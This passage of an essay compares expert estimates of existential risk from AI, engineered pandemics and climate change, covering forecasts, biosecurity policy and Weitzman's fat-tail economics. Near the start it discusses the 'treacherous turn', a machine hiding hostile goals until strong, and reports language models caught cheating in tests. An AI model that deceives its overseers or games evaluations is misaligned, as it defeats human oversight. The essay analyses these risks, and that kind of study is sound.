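They used it to compare the views of Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, a researcher trying to build AGI. For simplicity, they treated conditions 1, 2 and 6 as certain and considered only the three on which Bostrom and Goertzel disagreed.

Condition 3 depends partly on whether people would notice a machine's bad goals in time. Bostrom feared a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win. Goertzel thought a machine less clever than people would give itself away, since "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". Baum and colleagues called this possibility the "sordid stumble".

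On condition 4, Bostrom expected that giving machines human values would be very hard because those values are so complicated. Goertzel thought it would be harder than teaching them most other things, but not extraordinarily hard. On condition 5, Bostrom expected a machine to protect the goals it already had. Goertzel suggested that nearly all superintelligent minds might come to share a few values, such as joy, growth and choice, though he accepted that these values might still allow things people would find abhorrent.

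Modest differences on each point can produce a huge difference in the result. Suppose a pessimist gives each of the three disputed conditions an 80 per cent chance, and an optimist gives each a 20 per cent chance:

pessimist: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51 per cent

optimist: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent

The estimates differ by a factor of four on each condition, but by a factor of 64 on the catastrophe. These numbers are invented, and Baum and colleagues also offered their inputs only as illustrations.

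In 2025, METR's testers caught language models cheating, which bears on the first of these disagreements. The models had stumbled more or less as Goertzel predicted. But the testers could not have counted any deception that succeeded, so these cases cannot show that treacherous turns are unlikely.

Multiplying the probabilities also works only if each one assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. Suppose containment and safe goals each have a 50 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, both will happen 25 per cent of the time, but if they always happen together, perhaps because a careless company neglects both, the figure is 50 per cent. Someone who estimates six conditions separately and ignores these connections can easily get a probability that is much too low.

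Barrett and Baum were uncertain even about the structure of the tree. They did not know whether safety measures taken before a machine began to improve itself would be enough, or whether people would also need to correct it along the way, so they marked that gate "AND/OR?". If each kind of measure independently has a 20 per cent chance of failing, safety fails 4 per cent of the time when either is enough and 36 per cent of the time when both are necessary.

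The tree also covers only machines that improve themselves and then overpower humanity, not people who use AI to wage war or make weapons. For the purposes of the paper, Barrett and Baum assumed that humanity losing control of its future would not in itself be a catastrophe, although they said that others might reasonably disagree. A probability calculated from their tree would therefore cover less than Ord's figure does.

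### Are rough numbers better than none?

Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, concluded that no existing estimate of human extinction rested on a rigorous method suited to the problem. Seven years later, Beard and colleagues found that researchers often kept repeating poor estimates when better ones were available. They criticised the 2015 report for having no transparent method behind its probabilities, and most opinion surveys for paying too little attention to who took part and how uncertain the answers were.

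They recommended more structured ways of asking experts. In the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, members of a panel answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. By 2020 nobody had used it to quantify an existential risk. It can expose weak reasoning and help quieter members be heard, but it cannot supply missing evidence. Experts in a study that also used a structured method remained extremely uncertain about how far melting ice sheets might raise the sea.

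Beard and colleagues also describe an unpublished study by David Manheim, who asked experts on infectious disease about a natural outbreak that would kill a billion people. They tended to reject the idea at first, so Manheim asked for a fundamental reason why it could not happen and discussed what such a disease would have to be like. All but one then accepted that it was possible, and their answers agreed reasonably well, but they refused to be quoted because they feared for their reputations. Part of the gap between AI and other dangers may therefore come from professional habits, since people who worry about AI have often been eager to discuss extinction, while specialists in older subjects have found it embarrassing.

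Thorstad has argued that Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. If he is right only about those two, AI's lead over them grows. But his doubts about an intelligence explosion also count against a high figure for AI. If Ord exaggerated every risk by a factor of ten, the ranking would stay the same, with AI at 1 per cent. Such even exaggeration seems unlikely, because evidence limits what anyone can plausibly claim about asteroids or the climate, and there was very little evidence to limit claims about superintelligence.

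Pamlin and Armstrong had defended rough numbers in advance. They thought people might be ignoring these risks partly because nobody had put figures on them, and that a poor estimate would at least give others something to correct. Replying to Beard and colleagues in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, Baum (2020) added that better estimates would need large investments, and that researchers should design them to inform actual decisions.

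Baum's point helps show when a rough estimate is good enough. In deciding whether to fund some research on AI safety, it may not matter whether the risk is 1 per cent or 10 per cent, since either would justify the cost if the research had a reasonable chance of helping. Rough estimates are a poor basis for dividing a budget between AI and pandemics, because that decision depends on how the two risks compare. According to the 2008 poll, AI was two and a half times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause extinction. By Ord's figures it is three times as dangerous, and the figures in the 2015 report allow anything from zero to a thousand times.

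### Forecasts since 2020

The most careful comparison came from a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts, many of them specialists in AI, biology or nuclear weapons, and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. They made forecasts first alone and then in teams, where they read each other's reasons and tried to persuade each other.

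The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, and the median expert put it at 6 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among AI specialists. For an engineered pathogen, it was 0.01 per cent among superforecasters and 1 per cent among biology specialists. Both superforecasters and experts therefore ranked AI first, as the respondents in 2008 had done.

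The tournament's participants also gave AI a much higher chance of causing a catastrophe than of causing extinction. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. The superforecasters gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of causing one by 2100, and the AI specialists gave it 12 per cent. In each group, the median for extinction was about a quarter of the median for catastrophe, or less, though the warning about dividing medians applies here too. Unlike the 2008 poll, the tournament did not restrict the question to superintelligence, so participants could also consider other ways AI might kill hundreds of millions of people.

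The superforecasters' record gives only limited support to their estimates of extinction. Beard and colleagues note that such forecasters' advantage shrinks considerably when they look more than a year ahead, and nobody has a record of predicting extinction. The superforecasters also badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve. On average they gave it about a 2 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This mistake weakens any estimate of the danger that was low because they expected slow progress, though it does not show that they were wrong about the danger.

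ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that in the large survey of AI researchers published in 2024, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave advanced AI at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction or something equally bad. The median was therefore below 10 per cent on one wording and at least 10 per cent on another. Respondents were not asked to compare AI with other dangers, so their answers cannot show that they ranked it first.

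ÓhÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge centre's first executive director, does not rank the risks numerically in his review, and writes that researchers on the subject "must fumble in the dark with what we have". He is most confident about natural dangers. One study, based on how long humans and their close ancestors have survived, puts the natural risk of extinction below one in 870,000 per year, or about one in 8,700 per century. He considers nuclear war unlikely to kill everyone directly and knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could do so. For engineered pathogens, he cites both Ord's estimate of one in 30 and an earlier paper that called extinction extremely unlikely. He describes loss of control over AGI as the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction, but stresses that many leading researchers think it highly unlikely.

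Ord told 80,000 Hours that his 10 per cent estimate came from multiplying roughly a 50 per cent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20 per cent chance that they would not come through it safely. Someone who now thinks that such a machine is almost certain to arrive this century, and changes nothing else, should double the estimate to about 20 per cent. Progress in AI since 2020 gives much less guidance about the second probability than about the first, because language models have absorbed many human values but do not act on them reliably.

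## How did AI compare with engineered pandemics as a threat?

The early estimates that ranked AI as a greater threat than engineered pandemics came mostly from people in or close to the Oxford institute. Some people at Cambridge would have ranked engineered pandemics higher.

Biotechnology was the obvious comparison with AI because it was also advancing quickly and promised great benefits, and a mistake in one laboratory might harm people everywhere. In Price's 2013 essay, the Cambridge zoologist found the danger from AI far-fetched compared with that from designer bacteria, and imagined a near future with "almost an app for such things". He admitted he was no expert on AI, but added that in many fields even experts do little better than chance.

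Rees counted the misuse of biology among his most immediate worries. He summed up the biological danger as "error or terror", meaning an accident or a deliberate attack. He told Sergay that it was harder to control than nuclear weapons because a bomb programme needs large, specialised plants that inspectors can watch, while the equipment for altering a pathogen is small and many university and company laboratories use it for ordinary work. He thought rules for such work would be as hard to enforce worldwide as drug or tax laws.

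Catherine Rhodes, who worked on biological threats at the Cambridge centre, was less alarmed. She told Sergay that no biological threat was existential by itself, though one might be in combination with other disasters. She thought biological threats, taken alone, might rank below AGI.

### The bet with Pinker

On Long Bets, a website for public wagers whose winnings go to charity, Rees bet that one biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties within six months, and that those six months would begin before the end of 2020. Steven Pinker, who also doubted the danger from AI, took the other side in 2017 for $400. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article the two men wrote together, sets out their reasons.

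Pinker thought that any extreme event without precedent was unlikely. He argued that few people want senseless destruction, and only a fraction of those have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a deadly germ. Rees replied that rare, extreme events account for most of the overall risk, so years of steady progress prove little. Both could be right, because if such a disaster had a 5 per cent chance each year, there would be about an 81 per cent chance of four years passing without one, but the world could still expect one about every 20 years.

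Covid-19 then killed far more than a million people, but the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. In January 2021 most experts thought it had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner, but neither he nor Rees could rule out a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan, so they agreed to wait. By June they thought they might never be able to settle the bet, although an opinion article that month, The Star's *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren't ready* (2021), declared Rees the winner and cited 1.8 million deaths in 2020. People were still arguing about the virus's origin in September 2026, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on American research policy.

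Rees had also told Sergay that society might break down once the sick overwhelmed the hospitals, perhaps when as little as 0.1 per cent of the population was ill. Covid-19 overwhelmed hospitals in many places without causing a general breakdown, although a much deadlier disease might have. Scientists produced vaccines within a year. Even so, Rees and Pinker agreed that the world had been underprepared, whatever the origin of the virus.

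### The dispute over H5N1 influenza

While Price, Rees and Tallinn were planning their centre, virologists were arguing in public about the risks of experiments on the bird flu virus H5N1. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two research groups, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, reported that they had made it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human influenza. They wanted to help health authorities prepare in case the virus changed in a similar way in nature. Critics feared that such a virus might escape, or that somebody might copy the work to cause harm.

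Epstein (2025) writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that a board of experts advising the American government then recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out details that could help an attacker. Butler and Ledford reported in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board also feared full publication would encourage more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an accident more likely. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year (Epstein, 2025).

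In March the board considered revised papers and reversed its advice, voting unanimously to publish one and by 12 to 6 to publish the other. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the papers would not help anyone do harm in the near future and might improve the monitoring of bird flu. The minority thought one paper could help an attacker immediately but would take much longer to benefit public health. The government accepted the majority's advice in April.

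The United States had no general policy for such research when the dispute began. In October 2014, after safety failures at leading government laboratories, the government stopped funding some experiments that made viruses more dangerous. It allowed funding again in 2017, subject to review. Epstein points out that these rules, like a later version from 2024, covered only government-funded research.

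In July 2026 the government went further and banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in any of several listed ways. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Fifteen years after the H5N1 experiments, scientists still disagree about which research to restrict.

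### Pathogens and machines compared

The biggest difference in 2012 was that disease had a long record of harm and dangerous AI had none. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) collected much of that record, including the 1918 influenza and the epidemics that followed contact with Europeans and killed 98 per cent of the Western Abenaki, a people of north-eastern North America. But attackers have rarely managed to use disease on a large scale. Of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anybody, and they killed five Americans. The worst case of biological warfare in the paper's data was a Japanese attack on China that started a regional outbreak and killed an estimated 30,000 people. AI systems have since misbehaved in tests and in use, but they have caused nothing comparable to a great epidemic.

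The two dangers also involved different kinds of people. Rhodes put state biological weapons programmes at the top of her list, because terrorists could not match their sophistication. Rees most feared a fanatic who thought there were too many people and did not care which of them died. He expected governments, and terrorists with definite aims, to hold back because nobody can control where a disease spreads. A few groups have lacked that restraint. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as having sought biological weapons in order to cause human extinction, though ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that it meant to spare its own members. In the early argument about AI, even well-meaning developers could cause the disaster by giving a machine the wrong goal. That is still the main argument about losing control of AI, but people now also worry about deliberate misuse.

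Small groups have gained access to the two technologies in different ways. Scientists first read the human genome in a $3 billion international project, and by 2021 reading one cost less than $1,000. AI development has become more concentrated than Tallinn expected, and a handful of companies now build the strongest systems in enormous data centres. Governments can find these sites, so AI development has come to resemble nuclear weapons as Rees described them. However, almost anyone can use a finished AI system, and many people can download a slightly weaker one.

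Biology had more rules than AI. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development of biological weapons, and laboratories that handle dangerous germs have safety procedures and inspections. But the convention has no system for checking that countries obey it. Rhodes says that an attempt to create one failed in about 2001, and the Soviet Union was applying genetic engineering to weapons in the 1980s, despite the ban. In 2017 the convention's support unit had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. Even so, most governments and scientists accepted the ban on biological weapons. AI researchers had nothing similar in 2012, and governments have still not agreed to ban dangerous AI.

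Biology and AI both offered enormous benefits. The world eradicated smallpox for less than $300 million, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Sergay that AI on a telephone might one day diagnose tumours for people who could never see a specialist. A society can give up a few kinds of experiment on viruses and keep most of the benefits of biology, though scientists disagree about which kinds. It is much harder to separate the benefits of AI from its dangers, because the general skill at reaching goals that could make a machine dangerous also makes it useful.

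The 2013 American rules include a principle that Epstein calls "No Blue Sky", under which scientists should not make a pathogen that nature would be very unlikely to produce. Such a pathogen could escape, and studying it would protect people only from a disease that the research had made possible. Superintelligence raises a similar problem, because nobody will face one unless somebody builds it. AI companies can answer that a rival will build it anyway, but then the danger depends on what the companies expect of one another. An agreement among them could remove much of their reason to hurry, whereas no agreement among virologists could stop influenza from changing in birds.

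### Why disease seemed unlikely to kill everyone

Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought extinction by disease was very unlikely. A disease would have to reach remote communities and kill even the rare people with natural resistance, while doctors and governments tried to stop it. Natural selection may also make extinction less likely, because a germ that kills its hosts quickly often has less chance to spread.

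A virus also cannot look for another way onto an island that has closed its port, as a hostile machine might. People who release a disease can supply some of the planning that a virus lacks, for example by using several pathogens, but the outbreak may kill them before they can kill everyone else. Millett and Snyder-Beattie still did not rule out extinction, because disease has wiped out at least one mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island, and biotechnology might remove some of the natural limits on disease.

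They estimated the risk by three methods. For one, they simply used the 2008 Oxford poll's answers on engineered and natural pandemics.

For another, they began with a study of the risks of American research on viruses that might cause pandemics. It gave such research between a 0.002 and a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a global pandemic by accident. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that only a quarter of such research took place in the United States. Finally, they assumed that one in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe:

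low estimate: 0.002% × 2 × 4 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0000016% a year

high estimate: 0.1% × 2 × 4 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00008% a year

The remaining method extended a pattern in past attacks. In records of terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, attacks with at least ten times as many victims were about a third as common. If this pattern held for attacks of any size, about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than five billion people. With one attack a year, and a one-in-ten chance that an attack of that size would lead to extinction, the extinction risk would be about 0.00014 per cent a year. A similar calculation for wars gave 0.00005 per cent.

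Over a century, their results were:

| Method | Chance of extinction | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford poll | 0.05–2% | $0.13–$5 |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016–0.008% | $31–$1,600 |
| Past attacks and wars | 0.005–0.014% | $18–$50 |

None of these figures is reliable. Millett and Snyder-Beattie admitted that one in 10,000 was somewhat arbitrary. Many of the incidents behind their rate of one attack a year were hoaxes or hurt nobody, so that rate is probably too high. But past attacks cannot show what future technology will make possible, and those future capabilities were the main reason for worrying about engineered pandemics.

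The poll's estimate of 2 per cent for an engineered pandemic is about 140 times the highest estimate based on past attacks. That gap is also a reason to be cautious about the poll's 5 per cent for AI, because researchers had only judgements like those in the poll to go on. If the respondents overestimated both dangers by that factor, the AI figure should have been less than 0.04 per cent. But if the historical methods miss most of the danger from new technology, the poll may have been closer to the truth on both.

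### Why it still seemed worth preventing

Even the lowest of these risks seemed worth reducing if future generations counted. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that spending $250 billion over a century to improve health systems would cut the risk of extinction by a hundredth. They also assumed that humanity would otherwise have about 10^16 years of life ahead of it, roughly what ten billion people would live through in a million years. With the poll's 2 per cent, the cost of saving one year of life is:

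$250 billion ÷ (0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01) = $0.125

By the same method, protecting against attacks that kill tens of thousands of people costs between $250,000 and $2.5 million per year of life saved, even though it cuts deaths from such attacks by a fifth.

The case is much weaker for someone who mainly cares about people alive now. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discounted future benefits by 5 per cent a year, saving a year of life cost between $1,300 and $52,000 based on the poll, but at least $190,000 based on the other methods. Rich countries usually consider health care good value if it costs less than about $100,000 per year of life saved. The spending meets that standard only if the poll was roughly right, although in every case it is better value than protection against small attacks.

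### Mirror bacteria

In 2024 a group of leading biologists described a danger that could undermine several of the reasons for thinking disease would leave survivors. They called for a halt to research aimed at making "mirror bacteria". Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same forms. In mirror bacteria these forms would be reversed. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh's summary, the biologists argued that such bacteria would probably get past the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and that the natural predators of ordinary bacteria could not keep them in check.

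Mirror bacteria might live in soil, water and other species as well as in people, so they would not need to keep a human host alive to spread. They could reach remote communities without anybody planning it, and inherited resistance to ordinary diseases might not protect people against them. Without having any goal, they could therefore do some of what researchers had expected only a hostile machine to do.

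Nobody has made a mirror organism. The July policy on dangerous research (United States Government, 2026) bans federal funding for creating them, but does not yet cover privately funded work. Huxiu reports that no government has banned the research by law and that scientists disagree about whether to do so now. Biologists identified mirror organisms as something not to build before anyone had built one. AI researchers have found this harder because they cannot say in advance which improvement would make a machine too dangerous.

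### When AI helps with biology

The risk lists of the 2010s had separate entries for AI and engineered pandemics. By 2026, one of the main fears about AI was that it might help someone cause a pandemic.

Pinker's argument in the bet was that few people want mass destruction and only a fraction of them have the necessary skill. AI could weaken this argument by raising that fraction. Suppose that 1,000 people in the world want to cause a pandemic and one in 1,000 of them is able to. If AI made one in 100 of them able to, the number of dangerous people would rise from one to ten, even if the number who wanted to cause one stayed the same. These numbers are invented, and experts now dispute how much AI really affects the fraction who are able to.

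*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which had contributions from more than 100 experts, says that general-purpose AI systems can give details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The report also says it is hard to tell how much the difficulty of obtaining materials and making a weapon still holds attackers back.

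The dispute is largely about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn through practice and that written instructions leave out. If making a dangerous pathogen requires years of laboratory work, a chatbot's advice will not be enough. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on this idea and may create a false sense of security. One of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complicated chemical work to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage without formal training, but building a bomb is different from making a contagious virus, and one success doesn't show how many others would fail. The paper's criticism of the tests is stronger, since a model that does badly on a poor test may still be useful to an attacker.

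Governments have only begun to deal with the combination of AI and biology. The American policy of July 2026 applies to proposals to make dangerous organisms designed with the help of a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational work, even to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country or organisation that the government considers a security concern. One reason to leave computational work alone is that the same tools may help scientists find treatments and vaccines. The White House's science office is to convene a group to monitor biology and AI together.

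The old rankings are also harder to use because one forecaster might count a pandemic that somebody caused with AI's help under AI, and another might count it under biology. Adding the two risks together could count such a pandemic twice or leave it out, making the total too high or too low.

A machine pursuing its own goals might also use disease against people, and unlike a human attacker, it would not fear infection. No system is known to have tried this. Better vaccines and earlier detection of outbreaks would protect people whether a state, a lone fanatic or a machine had released the disease, so some of the money spent preparing for pandemics also reduces the danger from AI. These measures would not help against a machine that used other means.

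## How did AI compare with climate change as a threat?

Existential-risk researchers thought climate change was nearly certain to do great harm but unlikely to kill everyone by itself, whereas AI might never do serious harm but could well kill everyone if it went wrong. In 2002 Bostrom listed possible causes of extinction roughly from most to least probable, with badly programmed superintelligence near the top and runaway global warming last. In 2015 *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* classed extreme climate change as a "current" risk and AI as an "emerging" one.

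Some economists who worked on climate change ranked it above AI as a threat. In *How does climate stack up against other worst case scenarios*, an extract from their book *Climate Shock*, Wagner and Weitzman (2015) suggested that perhaps no other problem matched climate change when the probability of disaster was multiplied by its size. They called the chance of robots taking over the world "very, very small". These economists disagreed with those who ranked AI higher less about the climate than about AI and about how much worse human extinction would be than the deaths of a great many people.

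### Why people expected to survive it

Nobody had convincingly described how warming could cause human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh expects greater warming to worsen droughts, floods, heatwaves, famines and disease, and to kill a very large number of people. But people live in nearly every climate, and a cause of extinction would have to reach all of them. He reports that Toby Ord and William MacAskill both judged the direct risk of extinction to be very low. The most extreme possibilities depend on unusual conditions. In one model, the low clouds that shade much of the ocean broke up once carbon dioxide reached 1,300 parts per million, about three times today's level, adding another 8°C of warming. The modellers stressed how uncertain this result was.

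Warming is also gradual. Scientists can measure each tenth of a degree, and governments can change course as the damage becomes clearer, while people who feared a fast AI takeoff thought there might be only days to react. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) accepted that slow onset gives people more chance to learn, but pointed out that the climate can take centuries to respond fully to the gases already in the air. By the time people see that warming is worse than they expected, they may be unable to stop much of it.

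The science of climate change was also much better established. Physicists have known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and the Earth's past offers a rough test of its effects. According to Wagner and Weitzman, the air last held as much carbon dioxide as today a little over three million years ago, when the sea stood up to 20 metres higher and camels lived in the high Arctic. This record offers evidence both for and against treating climate change as an existential threat. A rise of 20 metres would drown many of the world's largest cities, even if it took centuries, but life clearly survived under those conditions.

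Climate change already had budgets and institutions. Governments had signed a treaty on it in 1992, and the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had been reviewing the research since 1988. An extra researcher or donor would therefore add less to work on climate change than to work on AI safety.

Wagner and Weitzman looked at the same facts and came to the opposite conclusion, because they measured the gap between what the world was doing and what it needed to do. The United States spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on its military, intelligence and security services, which helped to guard against nuclear terrorism, but it put far less effort into climate policy. A problem can receive a great deal of money and still not receive enough, but a donor cannot tell from the size of the gap what the next dollar will achieve. Wagner and Weitzman also admitted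 that they were not experts on the other dangers, and they did not ask how much anyone was spending on AI safety.

### Weitzman's tail argument

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman gave the best-known argument for worrying about climate change because of the small chance of extreme warming. His argument concerns climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed there. In 2007 the IPCC's best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C, but it could not exclude much higher values.

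How likely the higher values are depends on the shape of the probability curve far from its middle, which statisticians call its tail. In a thin tail, the probability of more extreme results quickly falls almost to nothing. In a fat tail, it falls much more slowly. In lecture slides, Weitzman (2011), in *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared two curves that agree about ordinary outcomes:

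| Climate sensitivity | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| At least 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| At least 6°C | 2% | 6% |
| At least 10°C | 0.00007% | 1.4% |
| At least 12°C | 0.00000003% | 0.8% |

The curves look the same in the first two rows, but at 10°C one probability is 20,000 times the other. Nobody has observed people living in a world that warm, so measurements are of little help in choosing between the curves.

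There is a physical reason to expect a fat tail. Without any feedback, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. Warming then causes other changes, such as more water vapour in the air, which cause further warming. If g is the strength of this feedback, then:

eventual warming = 1.2°C ÷ (1 − g)

As g approaches 1, the warming grows without limit, so a small error in g matters much more at the top of the range than in the middle. Weitzman used an estimate that warming would release enough gas from soils and other natural stores to add 0.067 to g. The table applies that addition to a middling estimate of sensitivity and to the two high ones he considered:

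| Sensitivity without the releases | g without them | g with them | Sensitivity with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 0.600 | 0.667 | 3.6°C |
| 7°C | 0.829 | 0.896 | 11.5°C |
| 10°C | 0.880 | 0.947 | 22.6°C |

Weitzman combined 22 studies of climate sensitivity and found about a 5 per cent chance that it was above 7°C and a 1 per cent chance that it was above 10°C. After adding the effect of greenhouse gases that warming would release from natural stores, and rounding down, he estimated a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude".

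Weitzman's "dismal theorem" explains why even such crude figures might matter more than the rest of the calculation. When people have limited data about a danger with no known upper limit, the probability of ever-worse outcomes can fall more slowly than the harm rises. The expected loss is then infinite, and standard cost-benefit analysis no longer works.

Weitzman made the loss finite by putting a value on the survival of civilisation, but the answer then depended heavily on that value. If survival is worth 1,000 times a person's consumption for each person alive, about ten times the usual value of a life, a 0.5 per cent chance of losing civilisation would justify giving up about 83 per cent of consumption. Few people would agree to that, and Weitzman did not present it as a policy. He wanted economists who left out the worst cases to defend that choice.

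*Climate Shock* used a milder threshold. Wagner and Weitzman chose 6°C as a level of warming that few would deny was a planetary catastrophe, and put the chance of eventually passing it at around 10 per cent. An invented example shows how such a chance can dominate the cost. Suppose that warming below 6°C would cost the world 3 per cent of its income, and warming above it 60 per cent:

expected cost = (0.9 × 3%) + (0.1 × 60%) = 2.7% + 6% = 8.7%

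More than two-thirds of the expected cost comes from an outcome that will probably not happen, so a government that planned only for the most likely amount of warming would overlook most of that cost.

### Why the argument also fits AI

Weitzman's theorem requires a possible loss with no clear limit and too little evidence to rule out the worst cases. Superintelligent AI meets both conditions at least as well as the climate does. A critic quoted in Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* raised this as an objection, arguing that biology and technology have fewer well-understood constants than geophysics, so anyone who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety". The economist William Nordhaus (2010) argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the kind of uncertainty people face and how strongly they dislike risk.

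Weitzman had already listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen or so possible catastrophes that might be as bad as climate change, and allowed that each might deserve its own analysis. But he compared climate change in detail with only two dangers, genetically modified crops and asteroids. He thought evolution had already tested so many combinations of genes that modified crops were unlikely to take over the wild, and that astronomers knew enough about asteroids to say that a large impact was extremely improbable. Neither argument applies to AI, which has no comparable record. He conceded that his view of climate change as the most critical danger might be "little more than raw intuition".

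Weitzman had also complained that other economists treated small, uncertain probabilities as if they were zero. Six years later, he and Wagner came close to doing this with AI. They cited limits that physicists had calculated on the chance of a particle collider producing a strangelet, hypothetical matter that might swallow the Earth. They then said that much the same applied to robots, but they had no calculation for robots and observed only that a robot takeover had never happened.

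Estimates of the chance of extreme warming came from published climate studies, so other people could check them and revise them when the evidence changed. This was an advantage over the AI researchers' estimates, which rested on personal judgement and which nobody could check or revise in the same way.

### Slow and messy dangers

Other researchers thought the field was comparing the wrong things. Environmental scientists had been developing the idea of planetary boundaries, which are limits on changes such as warming, pollution and species loss. The Earth might become much less hospitable if these limits were crossed. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* observes that researchers working on planetary boundaries and those working on global catastrophic risk seldom engage with each other's work, although both study threats to humanity as a whole.

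Baum and Handoh (2014), in *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms*, tried to combine the two paradigms. They noted that both groups of researchers rated their own threats as top priorities for humanity but were imprecise about important points. In their framework, the environment and humanity each have a boundary, and crossing either can change conditions drastically. For Baum and Handoh, the important question was whether crossing the environment's boundary would push humanity across its own. If so, protecting nature is also a way of preventing a human catastrophe; otherwise, civilisation might survive a disaster for nature. Their main example was phosphorus, which farmers need as fertiliser but which pollutes lakes and seas when it washes off the land. The framework gave the two groups a shared question, which researchers still had to answer for each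 kind of damage.

At a conference in Cambridge in 2018, Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer then working on a doctorate at University College London, divided catastrophic risks by how they appeal to people (*Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, recording, Kuhlemann, 2019). "Sexy" risks get more money and attention, while "unsexy" ones are complex and creep up slowly, so people neglect them, play them down or describe them as something else. The journal version, *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (Kuhlemann, 2019), classed many of the risks that researchers call existential as sexy, and questioned whether they were really so much more pressing than other global catastrophes. Sudden destruction by a clever machine is easier to picture and makes a better story than falling harvests, migration and weak governments, even if these together kill a great many people.

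Kuhlemann's main example was overpopulation, not climate change. There is some support for the claim that researchers redescribe such problems. *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* left population growth off its list because it acted through climate change and damage to ecosystems. But there were better reasons for caution about the subject than its lack of glamour. Beard and Torres note that some of the first books to warn about overpopulation, in the 1940s, were full of racial prejudice, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that researchers increasingly expect the world's population to peak and begin falling this century.

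Climate change only partly fits Kuhlemann's label of an "unsexy" risk. It is complex and slow, and people who studied human extinction tended to pass over it, but outside that small field it had far more scientists, treaties and newspaper coverage than AI safety. Kuhlemann's argument therefore works better as a criticism of what extinction researchers preferred to study than as an account of what humanity neglected.

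Researchers at the Cambridge centre considered another objection, that climate change might contribute to a catastrophe without being its final cause. In one paper, Beard, Holt and colleagues complained that nobody could verify the common claim that climate change was an imminent threat to humanity. They proposed a way to study the indirect effects of climate change, such as the strain it might put on food supplies and governments.

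How much these effects add to the risk depends on which danger they increase. Nobody has measured them, so the figures for them here are invented. Suppose that a hotter, poorer world raised the chance of a nuclear war this century from 10 to 12 per cent, and that one such war in a hundred led to extinction. That would add only 0.02 percentage points to the risk. But if international tension over the climate also made it harder for countries to agree on AI safety, and so raised the risk from AI from 10 to 11 per cent, it would add a full percentage point, ten times Ord's estimate for climate change itself. A low estimate for climate change as the direct cause of extinction therefore does not settle how much it matters to survival.

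### The replies from neglect and severity

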